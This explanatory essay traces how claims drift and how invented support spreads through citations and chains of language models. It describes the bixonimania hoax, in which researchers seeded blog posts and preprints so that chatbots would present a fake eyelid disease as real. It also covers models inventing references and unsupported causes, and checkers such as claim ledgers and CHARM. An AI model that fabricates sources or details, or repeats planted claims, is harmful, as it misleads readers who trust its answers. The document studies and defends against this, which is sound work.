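We can't tell from two cases how often citations distort their sources, but Cobb and colleagues checked more ordinary citations in 2024. They examined 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals and found that about 19 percent left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier work.

Checking citations by hand takes experts a long time. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) automated the work in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* and compared about 13 million pairs of sentences. Their programs found sentences in which an author reports a finding from a single earlier paper, then picked out the sentences in that paper that state results or conclusions. They scored how closely each of these matched the citing sentence, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones, and used the highest score as the citation's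 fidelity.

Most scores were close to 3.5. Fidelity was higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field or papers that anyone could read for free. It was lower when the first author was more senior. These patterns fit the idea that people describe a paper more accurately when they know it well or can easily open it, though the study didn't observe what anyone read.

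Chen and colleagues compared about 50,000 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original, and they matched in field and year of publication, but only one also cited an intermediate paper that had cited the original. The papers that also cited an intermediate scored 0.06 points lower on average for fidelity to the original, which the researchers call the telephone effect.

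That difference is very small. In two examples that the researchers print, a close match scores 4.15 and a poor one 2.82, a gap more than twenty times as large. But an average can hide a larger effect in a minority of cases. The average loss would also be 0.06 if one paper in ten lost 0.6 points because of the intermediary and the other nine lost nothing. The result does seem to depend on the quality of the intermediary. According to MIDAS's *Citation Fidelity*, a University of Michigan summary of a talk by Chen, faithful intermediaries added no damage, while unfaithful ones passed their distortions on.

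The comparison may also understate the effect, because an author can learn about a paper from a review and then cite only the original. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls this an invisible triangular citation. Such papers would have counted as citing the original directly, making the two groups look more alike than they were. But papers that cite an intermediary may differ in other ways, such as discussing the original more loosely because they cover more ground.

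A low score doesn't necessarily mean an error, since an accurate but very general summary also scores low. A misleading sentence can also score high. One saying that addiction is rare in patients who receive narcotics would match Porter and Jick's conclusion quite well, but it omits that the patients were hospitalized. The study is therefore a better measure of how far citations drift from their sources than of how often they mislead.

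### A disease invented for chatbots

On the open web, a claim can pass from a blog to a chatbot to a reader without the list of sources that scholars provide. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested this route by inventing an eyelid condition called bixonimania. She wanted to show her students how a few mentions on the web could lead language models to recognise a condition as a disease.

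Her team began in early 2024 with two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates to "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light turned people's eyelids pink. It has the usual sections and reports a 15 percent rise in pigmentation and a p-value below 0.001. It also has plenty of warning signs. The participants were "fifty made-up individuals". The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. Some participants had skin types Q to Z on a scale that only runs from I to VI. The paper lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for its work in "advanced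 trickery", and from the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

Chatbots soon described the condition as real. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease and so presupposed that it existed, while others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she gave only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Most people with sore eyes would therefore have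 heard about real conditions first.

The chatbots mostly repeated the planted claims rather than elaborating on them. Gemini gave the cause that the team had planted. Copilot called the condition "relatively rare", but it may have found something similar in an earlier post, since the trial preprint also calls the condition very rare. Better evidence of elaboration would be a symptom, number or treatment that appeared in none of the planted texts.

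The preprint server posted the trial on 6 May 2024, so the chatbots' April answers could not have relied on it. They must have come from the blog posts, perhaps together with the other preprint. Osmanovic Thunström had expected the preprints to be kept out of the models and doubted that so few blog posts would have any effect.

She explains the result mainly through Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that developers use to train models. But training and releasing a model usually takes months, and the word had been online only since early that year. The April answers therefore probably came from web searches that the chatbots ran before replying. She also mentions live search. A false claim can last longer through training than through search, because deleting a page removes it from later searches but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

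Search is particularly unreliable for invented words. A hoax page about conjunctivitis competes with thousands of medical pages, but a search for bixonimania in April 2024 could hardly have returned anything except pages by the people who made it up. Nobody writes a page explaining that a disease doesn't exist before someone has claimed that it does. If a model reads four such pages and finds no disagreement, that isn't independent confirmation, because all four come from the same team.

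The same would happen with a fabricated detail about something real but obscure. Few people would write about the Eastmere ferry's fares, so if a travel site publishes a model's invented fare cut, anyone who looks up the cut may well find only that site.

### One sentence in a medical journal

In November 2024, the invented disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. Their discussion cited the trial preprint to describe bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and added that research on the mechanism was underway.

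The wording changed between the preprint and the journal. The preprint's abstract describes the connection with blue light as "hypothesized", though its later sections call it a clear link. The preprint also recommends further research, but the journal version describes that research as already under way. This small invention makes the disease sound more real because it implies that other scientists are working on it.

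The surrounding text also made the sentence seem more credible. Banchhor and colleagues had just argued that long hours at a screen make dark circles worse, and their data showed an association. Patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe ones averaged 6.6. The researchers didn't measure anyone's exposure to blue light or report diagnosing any patients with bixonimania, but a reader could easily take the association as support for a disease caused by blue light.

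Osmanovic Thunström connects the case with a wider habit of relying on AI without reading the sources. That may be right, but the paper doesn't show whether its authors used a chatbot. They could have found the preprint with an ordinary search and read only the abstract, which mentions neither the made-up participants nor the Sideshow Bob Foundation. A careful reader of the abstract would have had only the odd skin types, the wrong wavelengths and the "r-BS design" in the title as clues that the preprint was fake.

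She also says that the journal citation made models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed paper now named it. This is plausible, since models in the medical experiments described earlier accepted false advice in a formal hospital note far more often than myths from Reddit. But she doesn't compare the same chatbots before and after the citation, and both the models and the search results kept changing. The last step of the loop, from the journal back to the chatbots, therefore rests on her observation.

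*Cureus* later retracted the paper, according to *Bixonimania* (2026), a Legal Insurrection blog post about the hoax. The preprint server withdrew the trial for fabricated content on 10 April 2026, after it had been online for 23 months under the names of Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024). Anyone who opens the preprint's page now sees a withdrawal notice, but people who find the claim in an older copy or in a paper that repeats it do not.

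People invented this disease deliberately. The experiment shows that models and at least one group of scientists would pass on a planted claim, but not how often a model's own inventions spread this way. Those would be harder to trace because nobody would know in advance which word to search for.

### References to works that don't exist

Three of the nine works in the bixonimania preprint's reference list have bixonimania in the title, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had started to publicize the disease. One is supposedly about managing the condition with blue light filters. A reader who glanced at the list would think that other groups had studied the disease for at least a year.

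Language models produce references like these without any plan to deceive. The title, authors, journal and page numbers of a reference follow familiar patterns, so a model can write a convincing one for a work that nobody wrote. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she had recently seen many reports of fake references in academic papers and that their number was growing exponentially. If later authors copy a fake reference from a published paper, a work that doesn't exist can build up a citation record.

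Research on misprints suggests that authors often copy references. Two people are unlikely to make the same odd typing error in a page number independently, so if the same error appears in many papers, most of their authors probably copied it from someone else's list. Using a mathematical model of how misprints spread in physics papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated in 2005 that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of their citations from other reference lists. In 1983, Broadus studied a wrong title from a well-known work of sociology and found that 23 percent of the citing papers reproduced the error.

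Both findings come from Chen and colleagues' review of the literature, and both predate language models. Someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper, since an author can read a paper carefully and take its page numbers from another list. This can't happen with a nonexistent work. But such a work may also be cited less often, since anyone who tries to open it will discover the problem and may drop the reference. We therefore can't use the estimates for misprints to infer how often people copy invented references.

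Shared errors are also weaker evidence of copying when models write the reference lists. If the same strange misprint appears in two lists written by people, copying nearly always explains it. But two models may invent the same nonexistent paper separately, since copies of one model can make the same arbitrary choice. To show that an invented reference had spread from one paper to another, a researcher would need further evidence, such as an unusual detail that only the earlier paper could have supplied.

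In the one documented case here, the invented references didn't spread. Banchhor and colleagues cited the bixonimania preprint itself but none of the three works about bixonimania in its reference list.

### What a reader finds behind a reference

A reference looks much the same whether its source is misdescribed, missing or one of several copies, and readers can see the difference only by following it. Suppose a report says the Eastmere ferry carried 40,000 passengers in 2023, when the true figure was 24,000.

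| Problem | What the report cites | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| A real source, misdescribed | The ferry's annual accounts | The accounts exist, but they give 24,000 |
| A nonexistent source | A "Harbour Authority Traffic Review" | Nobody ever published such a review |
| Several real pages with one origin | A travel site, a council page and a local blog | All three give 40,000, and all three took it from the newsletter |

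The opioid letter belongs in the first row because Porter and Jick's data were real and the damage came from how others described them. The two 2023 papers on bixonimania belong in the second row. Greenberg's network fits mostly in the third row because its many reviews led back to four papers from one laboratory, though it also contained misdescribed sources.

Looking up a cited work is enough to reveal that it doesn't exist, and reading a real one can reveal that it was misdescribed. These checks don't reveal that several pages took a figure from the same origin, because each reference is accurate. The reader has to trace where each page got its figure and then discount the repetition.

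The preprint that Banchhor and colleagues cited doesn't fit any row. It existed, its link worked, and it described a condition associated with blue light. The fabrication was in the content, so a reader had to judge the trial itself to detect it. Anyone who only checked that the source existed was more likely to be misled by this preprint than by an invented reference.

A claim can also move from one row to another as people publish it. Suppose a model invents the traffic review to support the figure of 40,000, and a travel site prints the sentence without checking. Anyone who looks for the review at this stage will find that it doesn't exist. A second model then searches the web and writes that the ferry carried 40,000 passengers, citing the travel site. The site is real and does give that figure, but the model has left out the name of the review, as often happens when text is rewritten.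 If the council's website and a local blog then take the figure from the travel site, a third model can cite three working pages for it. A search for nonexistent works would no longer catch the claim, although it would have caught the original sentence.

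## Checks that trace a claim back to its source

Most automatic checks would approve a false claim with three working references, because they compare the claim with other texts that already contain it. To find the error, someone has to trace the claim back to where it entered the chain. Researchers proposed several systems for this in 2026. Some record each claim's history, while others compare later texts with the original evidence.

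### What common checks compare

A faithfulness check compares a text with its source, and a factuality check compares it with real-world facts. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), researchers haven't always distinguished the two, because some treat the source as the facts. By that standard, an accurate copy of the Eastmere newsletter's mistake would count as factual.

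In a chain, the source is usually the previous model's text. If that text gives 40,000 passengers for 2023, a faithfulness check will approve the figure in every later text. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote sentences from true and deliberately false data, and judge models scored them for faithfulness from 1 to 5. False data lowered the average score by only 0.05 points with one judge and 0.18 with another, and the judges couldn't reliably tell which data were false. A faithfulness judge should behave roughly this way, but it offers no protection against a false input.

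The same check should work better on details a model has just invented. The fare cut isn't in the previous text, so a check at the handoff where a model adds it could catch it. One handoff later, the fare cut is part of the input, so it will pass the check.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, argues that checking each step separately cannot find an error that grows along a chain, because each output is coherent with the corrupted text before it. This holds for a percentage correctly calculated from a false figure. But an invented fare cut can be coherent with a reported rise in traffic without following from it, so a strict check would reject it. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why single-step checks miss inherited errors than of why they would miss invented support.

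Consistency checks have the opposite weakness, since they pass any detail that a model invents to fit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) illustrates this with two opposite statements, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If a model accepts both, a program can detect the contradiction without doing any arithmetic, but if the model accepts only the false statement, the check misses the error because nothing contradicts it.

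Another consistency check asks a model the same question several times and looks for disagreement. It misses what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent errors, where every sampled answer has the same wrong meaning. A false figure in the input will probably produce such errors, because every answer can copy it. A cause the model invents could be easier to catch this way, since the model may name a fare cut in one answer and a festival in the next.

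A reviewer without the source, like the one in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, can judge only plausibility, and a good writer's mistakes look plausible. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers without access to the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong maths answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to make obvious slips, while stronger ones carried an early mistake through a well-organised solution. These models are old, and better verifiers will catch more. But even a better verifier, which can try to solve a maths problem itself, can't work out by reasoning how many people took a ferry.

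### A ledger for the Eastmere ferry

To expose invented support, a provenance record must include each claim's origin, the exact passage that supports it, any hedge in that passage, what each model did to the claim, and the number of independent sources that support it.

The ledger below is an invented example. It belongs to a final report stating that a spring fare cut raised the ferry's traffic by 25 percent to 40,000 passengers in 2023. The report cites a council briefing and the tourist board.

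| Claim | Origin | Supporting passage | Original hedge | What models did | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 passengers in 2023 | Local newsletter | "It may have carried 40,000" | "May" | The second model dropped "may" and the newsletter's name | 1, because the briefing and the tourist board both copied the newsletter |
| A rise of 25 percent | Second model | 32,000 in the 2022 accounts and 40,000 in the newsletter | "May", from the 40,000 | Calculated (40,000 − 32,000) / 32,000 | 1 for each figure |
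| A spring fare cut caused the rise | Third model | None | None | Added it while writing the report | 0 |

A reader can see at once that nothing supports the fare cut and that the two citations amount to one source.

The ledger shows that the 2022 figure came from the accounts, so a checker would know to look there for the 2023 figure and would find 24,000. The ledger alone doesn't show that 40,000 is false.

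The last column is the hardest to fill in. A program can log that a model read the council briefing, but it can log where the briefing's author got the figure only if that author was another model in the same system. Otherwise, someone has to track down the figure's source.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on such records, distinguishes a text's origin from the evidence that supports it. For example, the 25 percent comes from the newsletter's figure, but that doesn't make it true. Software can log which documents a model opened, but it always takes judgement to decide whether a document supports a claim. The model's own citation is the weakest evidence of support, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests a complete provenance chain, and the systems' descriptions don't report any protection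 against someone altering the record afterwards.

### What happened when models received a record

Cao and Dou ran their five-stage chains a second time with a record attached to each claim. The record listed the claim's source, the evidence, whether the evidence supported the claim, and the stages the claim had passed through. It had no separate field for hedges or for the number of independent sources. The results after the fifth stage were very different from those of the text-only chains.

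| Measure after stage five | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported fraction of the text | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
| Texts that kept the claim and added to it | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Texts that contradicted the claim | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |

This is the most direct evidence that a safeguard can reduce newly invented support, because the measure covers any unsupported detail rather than one known error. The system did not verify or block any claims, so the whole change came from the models' inputs and the required format of their replies.

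Much of the improvement may come from models copying the claim. In the mixed chain, the first three models' texts showed no measurable drift from the original claim, so the models probably repeated it almost word for word. The record came with a structured form that had its own field for the claim, which may have encouraged copying. Cao and Dou didn't test the form without the provenance information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of that information.

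Copying is enough for passing on a claim, but a model writing an analysis also needs to draw conclusions. The fall in contradictions may include some lost corrections, since a statement that contradicts an unsupported claim can be true.

The models also didn't always preserve the record. At the fourth stage of the mixed chain, only 64.6 percent of Mistral's outputs reproduced it correctly. The figure rose to 99.9 percent at the next stage, but that stage was scored against the record its model had received, which could still contain earlier errors. A program should therefore hold the master copy rather than rely on each model to repeat it.

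### Comparing every stage with the first evidence

Mishra's system, CHARM, runs alongside a five-stage pipeline that searches for documents, reasons about them and writes an answer. It has four components. The first measures whether the retrieved documents support each stage's output, and the second measures how far the meaning has shifted between stages. The third looks for unexpected rises in confidence, estimated from the probabilities the model gave its own words. The fourth combines these measures, each between 0 and 1, and stops the pipeline if the total reaches 0.55:

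total = 0.4 × lack of support + 0.4 × shift in meaning + 0.2 × excess confidence

Mishra tested CHARM on three collections of questions that require combining facts from several documents, and on a set built for the purpose.

| Test set | Planted error | Runs with an error | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | A false document in place of the top search result | 500 | 92.5% |
| MuSiQue | A misleading hint before the second stage | 400 | 86.1% |
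| 2WikiMultiHopQA | False passages designed to rank well in searches | 400 | 87.8% |
| Custom set | 50 errors of each kind above, and 50 runs with hedges removed | 200 | 91.2% |

Overall, CHARM detected 89.4 percent of the errors no later than one stage after they entered. It raised false alarms on 5.3 percent of clean runs. (Mishra gives the number of clean runs as 500, but the listed groups add up to 600.) SelfCheckGPT, which compares several samples of the final answer, detected 24.3 percent, and a model reviewing its own answer detected 12.8 percent.

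The comparison with output-only detection is hard to interpret. SelfCheckGPT runs only at the fifth stage, which is too late to count as early detection of an error planted at the first or second stage. Mishra doesn't explain what rule produced SelfCheckGPT's score. If any detection before the final output counts, CHARM's score is 100 percent. The result clearly favours checking earlier stages, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

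CHARM could also miss invented support because of how it adds up its measures. If a model invents the fare cut, the lack of support can add at most 0.4 to the score, so the other measures have to add at least 0.15 for CHARM to flag the claim. They may fall short, because a sentence about fares may not change the meaning of a text about ferry traffic much, and a model can invent a cause without becoming unusually confident.

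If the first document is false, later claims can match it perfectly and still be wrong. CHARM therefore also compares each stage with a summary of the top three search results. This helps if the other two results are right, but not if all three took the figure from the newsletter.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors can be unusually easy to spot, and Mishra acknowledges that the ones in these tests were designed to differ in meaning from the truth. When each run in the custom set also included three false documents similar to the right one, detection fell from 91.2 to 84.1 percent and false alarms rose to 7.8 percent.

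Mishra also ran CHARM on 50 HotpotQA runs that had gone wrong without any interference. It flagged 38, and manual inspection found that an error had spread through the stages in 34 of those. In the 12 runs it missed, the error appeared only when the model wrote the final answer. This is a worrying gap for detecting invented support, because writing up results is the stage that most calls for an explanation.

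*AgentHallu* (2026) tested how well models could find the step where a natural error began, using 693 records of agents' work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the responsible step in 41.1 percent of cases, and in only 11.6 percent when the error involved the use of a tool. These figures aren't directly comparable with CHARM's, because locating an error is harder than detecting one, but a system that rolls a pipeline back to its last clean stage has to do both.

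### Checking that a reference exists

Automated citation checkers only check whether a reference matches a real publication. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among five agents. The first extracts the title, authors and other details from a paper's reference list. The second looks for the reference among those the system has already verified. If it isn't there, a third searches the web, and a fourth searches scholarly databases if the web results are inconclusive. The fifth, a judge, compares the details and decides whether the reference is real or fake.

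Their benchmark has a generated set, in which they altered real references, and a set of references from actual manuscripts.

| Checker | Fakes caught, generated | Real references flagged, generated | Fakes caught, manuscripts | Real references flagged, manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 2,428 of 2,500 | 136 of 3,586 | 444 of 467 | 149 of 2,889 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,284 of 2,500 | 0 of 3,586 | 366 of 467 | 1,379 of 2,889 |
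| GPTZero | 1,809 of 2,500 | 623 of 3,586 | 338 of 467 | 1,358 of 2,889 |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the real references in the generated set but nearly half of those from manuscripts. The real references in the generated set came from official bibliographic records, so they were probably much tidier than the ones authors write.

As evidence that their generated errors resemble natural ones, Shi and colleagues report that the commercial checker GPTZero caught about 72 percent of the fakes in both sets. But its false alarms on real references rose from 17 percent in one set to 47 percent in the other, so the sets differ in a way that matters to wrongly accused authors.

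Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, reduce this risk by adding a third verdict for references that the evidence can't settle. Their system, CiteTracer, identified 929 of 957 known fabrications and left the other 28 unresolved. This test included only fabrications, taken from papers that conferences had rejected for containing them, so it can't measure false alarms. On a separate generated set, CiteTracer wrongly labelled 3 percent of genuine references as fabricated when it received clean bibliographic data and 7 percent when it had to read them from a PDF. Li, Lin and Ma want a person to check every flagged reference before an editor acts on it.

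Neither system checks whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. A citation to the bixonimania preprint would have passed while the preprint was online. CiteTracer also treats non-academic sources as unresolved, so it might not flag an invented harbour authority review as fabricated.

### Discounting agreement that adds nothing

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording an agent's current beliefs and why they changed. A "belief" here is a stored commitment that affects what the agent does next, not a human-like state of mind. Each entry records the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and how open the belief is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" limits or rejects large changes that rest on little evidence.

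The proposal also addresses false corroboration. When other agents agree on a claim, the system multiplies their influence by a number between 0 and 1. That number falls if their sources aren't independent, their evidence is weak, they seem to be coordinating, or they all belong to one cluster. If the council briefing and the tourist board both copied the newsletter, their agreement should count for little. But the paper doesn't give a formula for combining these factors or explain how an agent would find out that two documents share an origin.

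An early prototype lowered the share of unsafe responses in 1,013 deception cases from 67.9 to 8.2 percent and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless ones. In another 400 cases, it stopped every attempt to make an agent use a malicious tool. These tests covered only deception and attacks, so its effect on invented supporting detail in an ordinary chain of models remains unknown.

### Which checks can find an invented detail

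To detect new support, a check has to start from the later text and trace each claim back to its source. Searching for a planted figure would miss the fare cut, which nobody planted. The main kinds of check would give these results in the ferry example.

| Check | The false 40,000 | The invented fare cut | Two documents with one origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a planted error | Found, if researchers planted it | Missed | Missed |
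| Comparison with known figures | Found, if the list includes 2023 | Missed | Missed |
| Internal consistency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Faithfulness to the previous text | Missed | Found only at the handoff where it appears | Missed |
| Faithfulness to the original documents | Missed, if they include the newsletter | Found at any stage | Missed |
| Looking up references | Missed | Found only if it cites a nonexistent work | Missed |
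| Claim ledger | Traced to one hedged source | Found, because no passage supports it | Found, if the record includes their origins |

Like the ledger, the check that Xie and colleagues place between agents treats a claim as unconfirmed until outside evidence supports it.

These checks take time and can interrupt correct work. CHARM adds about 215 milliseconds per stage, which is short compared with most model calls, but its most reliable remedy, a second agent with separate sources, doubles the computation. False alarms may be a bigger problem. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain an error and CHARM performs as it did in Mishra's tests, it will correctly flag about 45 runs and wrongly flag about 50, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

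A strict rule can also remove useful reasoning. A model with the correct accounts can calculate that traffic fell by a quarter, even if no passage in them includes that figure. A checker that requires a supporting passage for every sentence would then delete this true conclusion along with the fare cut. Recording the calculation and its inputs in a ledger avoids this problem for arithmetic. Explanations are harder, because a model may have good grounds for suggesting a cause that no document states. It could label the cause as its own suggestion, but later models would have to keep the label.

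### Checkers that make the writer's mistakes

Many of these systems use a model to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and that model may make the same mistake as the writer. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

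If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share only to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 percent. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore help more than choosing a less similar one.

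The experiments, on 15 models with public weights, had similar results. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' internal activity to predict whether claims were true, errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families than in pairs from the same family. With one prediction method, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. In the worst case for the models' written answers, 37 percent of the claims that both accepted were false. This share should be lower in texts where most claims are true, because the tests paired each true claim with a false one.

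Some newer models' mistakes overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of whether agents' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on programming tasks. A second checker could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes in such work, where both can inspect what the agent produced. Both may still accept the newsletter's figure if neither can see the ferry's accounts.
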